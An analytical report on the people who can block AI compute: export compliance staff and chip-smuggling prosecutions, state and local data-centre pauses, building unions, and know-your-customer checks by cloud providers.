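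In December 2025 BIS sent its own inspector, who was independent of Supermicro and had nothing to gain from the sale, to check on the servers. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared the replicas again, this time with fresh labels, and Sun answered the inspector's questions while posing as someone from Company-1's law firm. The same people as before had arranged what the inspector saw, and they had had time to prepare. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the inspector was deceived.

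Neither the department's release nor the press accounts of the indictment explain what stopped the shipments. It may have been the inspection, or the FBI may already have had other evidence. Prosecutors have private messages, payment records and surveillance footage of Sun preparing the replicas. Supermicro's compliance team probably had none of these, and it could not search a broker's phone for the messages.

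Some of the people involved seem to have had doubts. According to Gerut, the Company-1 executive sent Liaw an article about chip smuggling in March 2025 and said he was "very concerned". Liaw reassured him and kept asking about orders. Rewards for informants are aimed at insiders with such doubts, who know more than any auditor is likely to find out.

### Did the buyer have room for the servers?

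Prosecutors also say that Chang helped produce false leases to make it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. This suggests that the compliance team had asked a good question. AI servers are useless without a building that can power and cool them, so a buyer with far more servers than capacity may be buying for someone else.

The size of the gap can be estimated from server prices in another case. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy almost 9,000 servers. If each drew 10.2 kilowatts, they would need about 90 megawatts before cooling. Company-1 also bought servers with newer chips, which differ in price and power use, so the true figure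 could be well above or below this. Still, this estimate is close to the 100-megawatt data centre that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled, and a company with a data centre that size could easily say where it was.

The warehouses should have raised the same suspicion, even if an auditor found every box in place. At $280,000 each, 2,107 real servers would have been worth about $590 million, and the customer would have been leaving them in their boxes to lose value as better AI chips came out.

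A young cloud company may order chips long before its buildings are ready, not to smuggle them but because supply is short and its customers are waiting. If suppliers refused every buyer that lacked the electricity to run its chips today, only established cloud companies could buy, which is a good argument against rejecting such orders automatically.

That explanation is less persuasive once the servers have arrived, and even weaker if deliveries continue while no site gets closer to opening. A company that really is growing should also have dealings with outsiders who can confirm it, such as a utility that has agreed to supply power or a landlord who recognises the lease. Missing capacity is therefore a reason to hold the order until the compliance officer has spoken to one of them. Asking the customer for another document would not have helped here, since Company-1 could allegedly produce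 as many as the team wanted.

### When somebody did stop the chips

Less than two weeks after the Supermicro indictment, the Justice Department charged two American citizens and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia took the case as proof that its vetting works. It told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had tried several times to get through its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us".

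Nvidia has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible, because the company sees a great many orders and can afford to lose a doubtful one when demand is high. The last two words of its statement matter, however, because these buyers, like Megaspeed, could still try a server maker or a reseller. Nvidia also says that it refuses service and support to diverted systems after delivery, but the buyers of the Supermicro servers were evidently willing to do without.

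In Texas, law enforcement seized part of a consignment before it left. The Justice Department announced the investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and that the shipping papers gave false descriptions such as "adapter modules". Officials say they seized chips worth millions of dollars and kept about $100 million more from going overseas.

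The US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets. More than $50 million of its funding came from companies and individuals with ties to China. A supplier who had asked how such a firm could pay for AI chips would have had good grounds to refuse the order, but government agents intervened instead. The authorities also arrested two other people, whom they accuse of mislabelling chips bound for China. In a complaint filed in the same federal district, published by the US Department of Justice (2025), a Commerce Department agent swore that another man had conspired to break export rules from November 2023 onwards. Both sets of claims are much less secure than Hsu's plea.

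The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders in those countries to send the servers to China. No court has tested these claims, but if they are true, Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026 came too late to stop most of the hardware.

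According to the packing list, the 27 servers in the purchase order went to Kuala Lumpur. The Los Angeles Times reports that one of Lui's alleged partners soon emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If so, an official in the transit country knew about the diversion. It is unclear what the official did with the information, and it may never have reached anyone checking Lui's next order.

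Prosecutors also point to the payments. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia, although shipping companies do not normally buy servers for themselves. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* alleges a similar pattern at ALX Solutions, another exporter. ALX allegedly received nothing from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting, but did receive money from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company.

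Comparing the customer's name with the payer's is a simple and useful check, but few people can make it. The manufacturer who sold to Lui would have seen an ordinary payment from Earthmade, an American company. The foreign money had arrived one step earlier, where only the exporter (the alleged smuggler) and its bank could see it.

Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over exports of servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. They say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. An attempt to export another 56 failed before they left Taiwan. Prosecutors call one of the accused, an Nvidia manager, the "key figure". He was responsible for authorising the release of the chips and was one of the people whose approval was supposed to prevent such exports.

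### Why these cases cannot give a catch rate

| Case | Said to have been sold or smuggled | Said to have been stopped | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion sold; at least $510 million diverted | No figure | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one fugitive |
| Hao Global | $160 million scheme | About $100 million, plus seizures | Guilty pleas |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million | No figure | Charged |
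| Taiwan | 74 servers | 56 servers | Nine people charged |

In the Taiwanese case, the authorities stopped 56 of 130 servers, or 43 per cent. This is not their catch rate for smuggled servers in general, since the figures cover only a scheme that came to light, perhaps because its last attempt failed. Calculating that rate would require the total number of servers that smugglers tried to move, including those that nobody noticed.

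We can't tell from court files what share of smuggling schemes investigators catch. If they uncover ten schemes in a year, that could be half of 20 or 5 per cent of 200, and the ten court files would look the same either way.

The schemes that reach court are probably not typical either. The alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case placed enormous orders for well over a year, used American banks and discussed the plan in writing. A buyer who ordered 20 servers through a relative's company and then stopped would be much harder to find. The usual scheme may therefore be smaller and more carefully run than the ones in court records.

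A rise in prosecutions over time might mean more smuggling, or it might only reflect the recent growth in BIS's enforcement budget. The results of end-use checks are not a fair sample of customers either, because specialists choose the ones who already look suspicious.

Visits to randomly chosen buyers would give a better estimate, provided that inspectors checked that the machines worked. If they only counted boxes, the results could be misleading. Company-1 passed its audit in August 2025, so such a survey would have counted it as an honest customer. An estimate of total smuggling has to draw on evidence from outside the courts, for instance by comparing the computing power that Chinese companies appear to be using with what they could have bought legally or made at home.

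### How checkers fail

Telling checkers to be more careful will not help much if the customer writes every document they read. The manufacturers that received Lui's alleged end-user papers may have read them conscientiously, but they needed evidence from somebody who did not depend on Lui. Getting such evidence depends on how checks are designed.

Better evidence does little to help a checker who is overruled. Supermicro's compliance team had apparently noticed enough to hold the shipments, but it lacked the power to keep a hold in place against a director who wanted it lifted. Any further evidence would have gone to the same executives. Supermicro has since promoted its head of trade compliance to acting chief compliance officer, and its independent directors have opened an investigation that covers the compliance programme. These steps will help if the new officer can refuse a board member's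 demands.

Sales incentives can weaken a check without anyone lying or giving an order. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. The goods had gone through a distributor in Dubai on six occasions between 2001 and 2003, and BIS said that the company's senior director of strategic sales knew, or had reason to know, about the embargo. Nobody accused Liaw or the other founders at the time. Supermicro paid about $455,000 in fines and penalties to three agencies and set up an export control programme. In their sentencing memo, prosecutors described the fines as enough to deter other companies, but fines of that size seem less likely to deter now that a single customer can bring in $2.5 billion.

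Supermicro's shareholders make a related claim in a civil suit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders*, they quote a former employee as saying that a senior sales executive had asked Nvidia to release chips whose serial numbers matched diverted ones. Supermicro denies that the executive managed its relationship with Nvidia or decided who got the chips. The quotation is second-hand and untested in court, so it adds little to the case against the company. But it describes a risk that any supplier faces when people who earn money from a sale can also ask for a blocked order to go through.

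The evidence of bribery is thinner. The indictment describes a friendly auditor and another who was enjoying the customer's hospitality, but the three counts brought in March did not include bribery, and a free evening out does not prove a corrupt bargain. The practical effect may be much the same, because an auditor who accepts entertainment from the company he is inspecting leaves the people he was sent to watch unsupervised in the warehouse.

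Finally, some of the people who could have refused a shipment were never asked to approve it. Lui's declared customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those countries did not yet need a licence, so no licensing officer had to consider the orders. Officials in the transit countries could investigate, but they depend partly on foreign companies for information. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had offered its inquiry only limited cooperation, while the company said it had been responsive. Under BIS's new licence requirement, an officer should now review orders like Lui's before they ship, but will still rely on the exporter's papers.

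## Who can stop a data centre from being built, and do they want to?

Officials can stop a data centre more easily than a shipment of chips, because a data centre is much harder to hide. A smuggler can put servers in a rented warehouse, but a large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and the officials who approve these can visit the site. In 2026 American officials and voters blocked or paused many projects, mostly over concerns about electricity bills, water use and noise. The electricians and pipefitters who build data centres could also cause long delays, but most of their unions are campaigning for construction to go ahead.

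### What each approval can hold up

Zoning usually comes first. If local rules allow data centres "by right", planning staff have to approve any project that meets the written standards. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) describes how counties such as Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia have begun to require special permits instead. The developer then has to provide site assessments and noise studies and defend the project at public hearings, and the county may still turn it down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, once a project is approved, it takes another 24 months to get chips running in the United States.

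State agencies issue environmental permits covering, for example, rainwater runoff from the building site or exhaust from generators. Withholding one can stop a project before site work begins. But officials normally have to base the decision on the pollution, not the building's purpose, and some permits are so routine that agencies issue them automatically.

The grid connection can take much longer. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, planned to study new users of 75 megawatts or more together in a group called Batch Zero. Most had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to take part, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That comes to $5 million for a 100-megawatt data centre. The results were due on 9 April 2027, more than eight months later.

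Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains that ERCOT sorts data-centre projects into those it has already studied enough, those it will study now and those that must wait for a later round. Developers make formal statements about their projects, and ERCOT can demand evidence. A developer that gives a materially false answer, or none, loses its place in Batch Zero. Like a licensing officer, ERCOT starts with the applicant's own account, but it has the advantage that a data centre can't draw more power than its connection will carry.

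The last approval is usually a certificate of occupancy, which a local building official issues once the finished building meets the safety codes. If an inspector finds faulty wiring or a missing fire door, the owner can't lawfully open until a contractor fixes it, which could take days or months. The owner may already have hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips waiting, so even a short delay is expensive. But an official who still withheld the certificate after the repairs would be exceeding her authority.

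### The pauses in Texas and New York

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre in the connection process before any more could move forward. The main reason, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), was that ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 per cent of them were for data centres. In his letter to the two bodies, issued the same day (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), Abbott also complained that some data centres had failed to comply with a state survey of water and power use.

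ERCOT immediately paused Batch Zero and stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres.

The second pause failed at first because the agency's online portal issued some permits automatically, and nobody had switched it off. It was still approving projects a month later, including some for OpenAI and Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits* (2026). After two watchdog groups reported more than two dozen such permits, the agency suspended 17 and closed the portal so that its staff would see every application.

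The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, which led to reports that Texas had lifted its freeze on 1,800 data centres. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* calls those reports half right, because there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December.

The 1,800 were also only requests, and many would never have led to construction. When ERCOT provisionally sorted the large projects in September, it put 66.4 gigawatts in its top category and 127.9 gigawatts in the group to study, and left 302.2 gigawatts out of Batch Zero. The pause therefore held back a great deal of construction, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

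New York's moratorium covers only some permits for large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order of 14 July stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts sites used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care or education. The pause lasts until another agency finishes studying the industry's effects. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

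At 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, a site just below the order's threshold could run nearly 40,000 H100s, before accounting for the power needed for cooling. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Tom's Hardware describes that bill as law, but Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) reports that Hochul issued her order instead of signing it. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the bill, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The group's support suggests the pause does not seriously threaten these companies' plans.

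The number of other states that have done the same is less clear. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) reports that five states have suspended approvals and 14 more are considering it, but does not name the five. New York clearly counts, and so does Texas if the grid pause is included. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project with strong local support. Maryland's governor ordered a review of projects of 25 megawatts or more but did not ban them, according to CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*. The five may include states that only tightened their rules.

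Some of the pauses and bans are much longer than others:

| Place | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | State environmental permits | About eight weeks |
| Texas | Large grid connections | From 3 August; apparently still in force in late November |
| New York | Discretionary state permits, 50 MW or more | About a year, with no fixed end |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | New projects | 150 days |
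| Baltimore County, Maryland | New projects | Until the end of 2027 |
| One Kansas locality | Sites using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Ten years, unless voters reverse it |

### Local bans and the November votes

Counts of local bans vary widely, so it is safer to treat them all as rough. Labor Notes, citing Tilton (2026), *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, reports about 700 cities and counties with bans or area-wide pauses. In June, Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 since 2023, most of them from 2026.

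US local governments have probably passed or attempted hundreds of data-centre moratoriums and bans. The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, lists 76, including failed attempts, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026), but its list must be far from complete. Nearly 40 local governments in Georgia have approved pauses, and Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* counts more than 30 in North Carolina, which would leave hardly any of the 76 for the other 48 states.

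Tilton found that these bans are mainly in metropolitan areas, although new data centres are increasingly going elsewhere. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets and Radde, 2026), found that 67 per cent of planned American data centres were in rural areas, compared with 13 per cent of those already operating.

Voters added to the restrictions in November, when 45 of 46 ballot measures to limit data centres passed, according to Labor Notes. Local officials certify each result separately, so the national totals come from private tallies, which differ slightly. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 of 41 results in favour of limits, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 restrictions passed and one result the other way. Chen's *Election results 2026*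 (2026), published the day after the vote, gives the election reference site Ballotpedia's total for the whole of 2026 as 46 of 47.

The compilers probably disagree about which measures to include, but they all found only one place where voters sided with the industry. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects are approved.

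Few of the successful measures were outright bans. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio did vote to ban data centres, by 76 and 77 per cent, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Elsewhere, voters approved temporary pauses or demanded a say in future projects. In the Midwest the most common measure was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, enough to run about 20,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. The Kansas ban applies to data centres that use a lot of water, so a developer might avoid it by using a different cooling system.

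A vote also comes too late for some projects, because state law often protects a developer that already has its approvals, according to the National Law Review. Voters may also need an official's cooperation to refuse a project. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax breaks for a data centre.

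Local officials can back down too. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed pause after a state senator told them they had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Elsewhere, developers have sued, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced their pauses. A small county may not be able to afford a long court case even if it expects to win.

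### How developers get round a refusal

Developers can often get around an official who blocks a project. The Texas audit probably did not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or data centres that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT's grid, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider these alternatives, and many already seem to be doing so. Labor Notes reports that proposed gas plants for data centres would nearly double the number of gas power plants in the country.

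But gas turbines normally need an air-pollution permit, so while both Texas pauses were in force, a developer that avoided ERCOT might still have needed the environmental agency's approval. The agency resumed issuing permits in November, which reopened this way around ERCOT.

A developer can also build in a different county or state. If a one-year pause stops a project before construction begins, starting again elsewhere saves time only when the developer can find land, power and permits there within the year. A company with several sites under way has an easier choice, since it can send its next servers to whichever one is ready.

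Getlen (2026), in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, asks why a developer facing such a delay would not go elsewhere. New York has 205 megawatts of large data centres in operation and another 9,797 planned. Texas has 98,633 megawatts planned, so moving all of New York's planned projects there would increase that total by about 10 per cent. These figures make a move look feasible, but they don't show that any refused project has led to a new one elsewhere. Some of the New York projects might never have been built anyway.

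Two North Carolina legislators who oppose local pauses have warned that the work might go to Virginia or overseas. Building abroad would be quick in some places, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes about 22 months in the Emirates. But the developer would then have to export its chips from the United States or comply with the export rules for foreign-made products, so a county board's refusal could in effect pass the decision to a licensing officer at BIS.

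### Would these officials refuse a dangerous AI project?

Most of the people who can stop a data centre from being built have no instructions to consider the dangers of AI. For Abbott's audit, developers answer questions about public subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbours and ownership. A developer could give good answers to nearly all of these by generating its own power, recycling its water and keeping the noise down. An official who then approved the data centre would be doing her job properly, even if it were used to train a very dangerous model.

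Local objections are similar. Bridges reviewed more than 700 policies and found that the main concerns included utility bills, water and local disturbance. In Joliet, Illinois, where residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks, nearly 80 per cent of voters supported restrictions, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

Some residents oppose data centres partly because they fear AI. Labor Notes lists mass layoffs from AI among their worries, and an NBC exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about AI itself. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 2 per cent of likely New York voters chose AI data centres as their most important issue in the governor's race.

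Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill explicitly about AI, which would stop new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the technology's dangers. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has introduced the same bill in the House. Neither chamber has passed it.

Developers can often satisfy the more common objections by spending money. St. Louis obtained about $15 million in community benefits in return for supporting a data centre. But in Maryland, politicians shelved a company's plans under pressure from activists, even though it had promised a record $110 million for local schools and amenities. Still, an official who has refused a project because of its water use has little reason to keep refusing once the developer has solved that problem.

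Some information collected for other purposes could help with AI governance. Maryland plans a public website listing each large project's location, developer, parent company, expected power demand and, if disclosed, main tenant. A server maker's compliance officer could check a customer's claim to have room for its order against this list. Maryland's list would not have exposed the false leases in the Supermicro case, because the buyer was in Southeast Asia, but a country there could publish a similar one.

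### Which building workers are hard to replace?

Besides an ordinary construction crew, building a data centre takes specialists such as electricians, high-voltage technicians, controls engineers and commissioning teams, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*. Many of these jobs take years to learn, so in the short run developers mostly have to hire people away from other projects. This hiring has already contributed to delays in some housebuilding in Texas.

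The shortage gives these workers leverage because delays are so expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figure for a three-month delay works out to nearly $2 million a day. In *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, Hsu interviewed a fourth-year apprentice in Virginia who earns $43 an hour before overtime. At that rate, 500 workers would cost about $215,000 for a ten-hour day, so a developer could double their pay for far less than a stoppage would cost.

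This makes scarcity very useful to an electrician who wants higher wages or safer conditions. It is less useful if she wants to stop the project, because the developer can offer the extra money to a replacement. Refusing on principle would stop the project only if most people with the same skill, at least those within travelling distance, also refused.

High-voltage and commissioning staff are probably in the strongest position to stop a data centre. There are relatively few of them, and much of their work comes near the end, when the operator has the chips but can't earn anything from them until they are switched on. A commissioning engineer who finds a real fault can also refuse to sign off as part of her job, which is safer for her than walking out.

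The unions' share of this work is uncertain. A spokesperson for the Associated General Contractors of America told AP that data-centre construction was probably about one-third union, like other commercial building. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union says it has members on more than 90 per cent of American data-centre projects. Both may be right, because a site with a few union pipefitters can still be mostly non-union. Local 26, the electricians' local for the Washington area, says it builds 97 per cent of data centres in Virginia. If that is accurate, its members could stop most of the electrical work there, at least for a while, by refusing to do it.

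### Why the building unions want the work

Local 26 does not want to refuse, since data centres provide about half of its members' work. One official estimates that they account for at least 40 per cent of the hours worked by members of the building-trades council in the Columbus area of Ohio. To refuse, leaders of these unions would have to ask many members to give up well-paid jobs. Shawn Steffee of the Boilermakers' Local 154 in Pennsylvania told AP that the local had recruited no apprentices for four years but now had a class of more than 200 because of the demand for power plants.

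Technology companies have strengthened this interest with formal agreements. According to Labor Notes, North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 trades, has made deals with OpenAI, Meta and the investment company BlackRock to fund apprenticeships and increase union hiring on data centres. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the electricians' and plumbers' unions formed a separate partnership with OpenAI and Blackstone, a different investment company, to fight moratoriums.

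The unions also lobbied against Maine's proposed pause, tougher standards in Illinois and the repeal of a tax break in Virginia. AP describes Democrats as having to choose between the unions and progressives who want stricter rules. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, said she had trouble winning her colleagues' support for a bill to regulate data centres because it was competing with a union-backed bill she considered weaker.

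This campaigning has had mixed results. Union members sat in the front row of a Joliet council meeting with signs calling for union jobs, and a resident complained that they had bullied people on the way in. Voters there supported restrictions anyway. Across the country, scores of candidates for Congress and governor won in November after promising tougher limits or bans. One was Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas and has called for an immediate moratorium.

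### Dissent inside the unions

Some of the workers are less enthusiastic than their union leaders. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine union locals that build data centres and heard many complaints about working conditions. An electricians' steward in California was working 58 hours a week on an Amazon site and was eager to leave. An apprentice in Ohio said her site had almost no fully qualified electricians to train her. Both used pseudonyms because their union's officers did not want members criticising the projects in public.

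Labor Notes is a publication for union activists, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to it, so these interviews can't show how common such views are. The complaints also have little to do with AI risk. Better hours and proper training would resolve most of them, and the workers would presumably then keep building.

National leaders of other unions, which represent office workers, flight attendants and nurses, have called for restrictions on data centres, mainly because they expect employers to use AI for surveillance, automation and fighting unions. But their members don't wire or commission the buildings, so they can do little on site, and the workers best placed to refuse that work have the strongest reasons to do it.

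In June the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, tried to keep the two sides united. Its convention acknowledged AI's threats to workers but also said that "responsible data center growth" was possible with union labour. Stephen Lerner, a veteran organiser, argues in *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026) that the building unions are misjudging their interests. He points to the construction of Washington's Metro, which absorbed union workers in the 1970s and 1980s while non-union firms took over other building work. The same could happen again if data-centre construction collapses. Even if Lerner is right, that risk is hard to weigh against a large pay packet now, especially for a young apprentice.

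### Would refused work go to states with weaker unions?

Don Slaiman of Local 26 argues that if unions automatically say no, the jobs will move to states where unions are weaker. He has a good case when a developer has not yet chosen a site, because a union that announced a boycott in one state would give the developer an obvious reason to look at another.

The argument is weaker when the refusal covers more than one place. If the pipefitters really have members on more than 90 per cent of American projects, a developer that moved to another state would often meet the same union there. It would also need electricians, who are already scarce in Texas, the state with by far the most planned capacity in Getlen's figures. A state's labour law doesn't determine who does the work either. Virginia is a "right-to-work" state, where unions can't require the workers they represent to pay fees, yet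 Local 26 claims the work on nearly all of the state's data centres.

Once construction has begun, the building can't move, so if workers refuse, the developer has to find others or wait. Mark McManus, the pipefitters' president, told AP that the data centres "would still be getting built" if his union refused. He is probably right, but they might take much longer. As a rough example, if union members do a third of the work and all of them refuse, a two-year project would take three years, assuming nobody replaces them and the others work the same hours.

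Contractors would bring in some replacement workers, and some union members would ignore the boycott. The law also limits strikes of this kind. A national refusal could still make building AI computing power slower and more expensive, but a single union local would probably lose the work to someone else.

Unions could also use this leverage without refusing to build. They might, for example, agree to build in exchange for an independent check that the servers on site match the order, or protection for a technician who reports a mismatch. The reported terms of their pacts with the technology companies cover apprenticeships and hiring.

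## Who can refuse or cut off cloud computing power?

A cloud company can refuse a customer even after the chips are installed and running, because it keeps the machines and can end the customer's access within minutes. A server maker, by contrast, can't take back a server it has shipped, and an electrician has little power over a building that already works. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, count the ability to end access among the main advantages of controlling cloud access over controlling exports. The drawback is that the cloud company's staff may never deal with a customer before it starts work, and they usually can't see what it is doing.

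### From a payment card to a contract

Cloud providers sell small amounts of computing power through self-service. The customer opens an account, enters a payment card and picks a machine from a list, and the provider's software starts it.

Most large providers also set usage quotas for each account, and a new account's quota for the best AI chips is often zero. A customer who wants to use these chips has to request an increase and may have to explain what they are for. Software can approve the simpler requests, while support staff consider the rest. The staff are mainly concerned about unpaid bills and a shortage of chips, so a customer with a good payment record and a plausible explanation will probably succeed.

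Renting a cluster of thousands of chips normally requires a negotiated contract. The customer commits to pay for months or years, and the provider's sales, finance and legal staff all have a chance to object. A know-your-customer (KYC) check fits most easily here, because the provider already has to find out whether the customer can pay.

No general rule sets the order size above which a person must give approval, and providers can change their own limits. In 2023 Amazon began letting customers reserve up to 64 servers with eight H100 chips each, for up to two weeks, through its ordinary booking system. A customer with a high enough quota could therefore get 512 chips without negotiating a contract. Buying those servers would have cost about $18 million at the price in the Earthmade purchase order.

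Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider that could refuse them computing power or cut it off. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. Inside such a company, the engineers who allocate chips can turn down a project, but their executives can overrule them. Even a developer that rents its computing power may face little risk of losing it if the provider is also one of its main investors.

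### What the provider can see

Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they know how much computing power a customer has used. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the customer can have done at most 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is usually thought to have taken about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer did not do a training run as large as GPT-4's.

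Providers find it harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing, because training a large model and running a finished one for millions of users both need a lot of computing power. The provider knows the type of cluster the customer ordered, how its chips are connected and how heavily the customer uses them. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to recognise a large training run from such data, though they caution that customers may try to disguise one. Egan and Heim stress that what the computing is for often remains unclear.

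A provider can't normally tell what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code and data. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for their own staff to see that code and data. Hospitals and companies with trade secrets value this protection, so providers have good commercial reasons to keep selling it.

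| Question | What the provider has | How a customer might mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Company papers, payment details | Use a shell company or reseller |
| How much computing power does it use? | Chip-hours | Split the work between accounts or providers |
| Is it training a large model? | Type of cluster, pattern of use | Disguise the pattern |
| What is in the model or its data? | Usually nothing | No deception needed |
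| What is it for? | The customer's own statement | Lie |

Like the compliance officer at a server maker, the account manager can investigate who the customer is but mostly has to take its word for what it intends to do. She has the advantage of being able to keep watching how the customer uses its chips. If a company that said it would run a small chatbot starts using them as if it were training a large model, she can ask why and suspend the account if the answer is poor.

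### Borrowing from the banks

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks for customers using very large amounts of computing power. They modelled the scheme on banking, where staff must establish who owns a client and report suspicious activity.

The check would depend on how many operations a customer had run. The suggested threshold was the number used to train a model like GPT-4, and providers would have to track each customer's total and start the check before the customer reached it. The customer would then supply its registration papers, the identities of its directors and ultimate owners, and a general description of what the computing power was for. Staff would compare these with government registries and keep monitoring the account.

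Cloud providers would report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. The government could order a provider to deny access, and could also use the scheme to enforce future safety rules.

Egan and Heim thought their threshold would cover only a handful of models in 2023. But they reported that the computing power used for training was doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest training runs would be eight to 64 times bigger three years later, and the same threshold would cover many more developers, so they wanted it reviewed regularly. Raising it too readily, however, could mean missing dangerous models as training methods become more efficient.

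When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money between accounts or days, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a project between several companies. A single provider might notice that the accounts belong together, but if the developer uses five providers, each sees only a fifth of the work. The providers would have to share information to detect the split, and Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict this.

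A rule also doesn't guarantee compliance. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985 and reporting rose sharply. In 2022, compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion. Cloud KYC should cost far less if it covers only the largest customers.

Heim and colleagues went further the next year and set out four roles for cloud providers. As securers, providers would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would record who used how much computing power, so that investigators could use the information after an incident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a developer had reported a large training run. As enforcers, they would limit or end access for customers who broke the rules.

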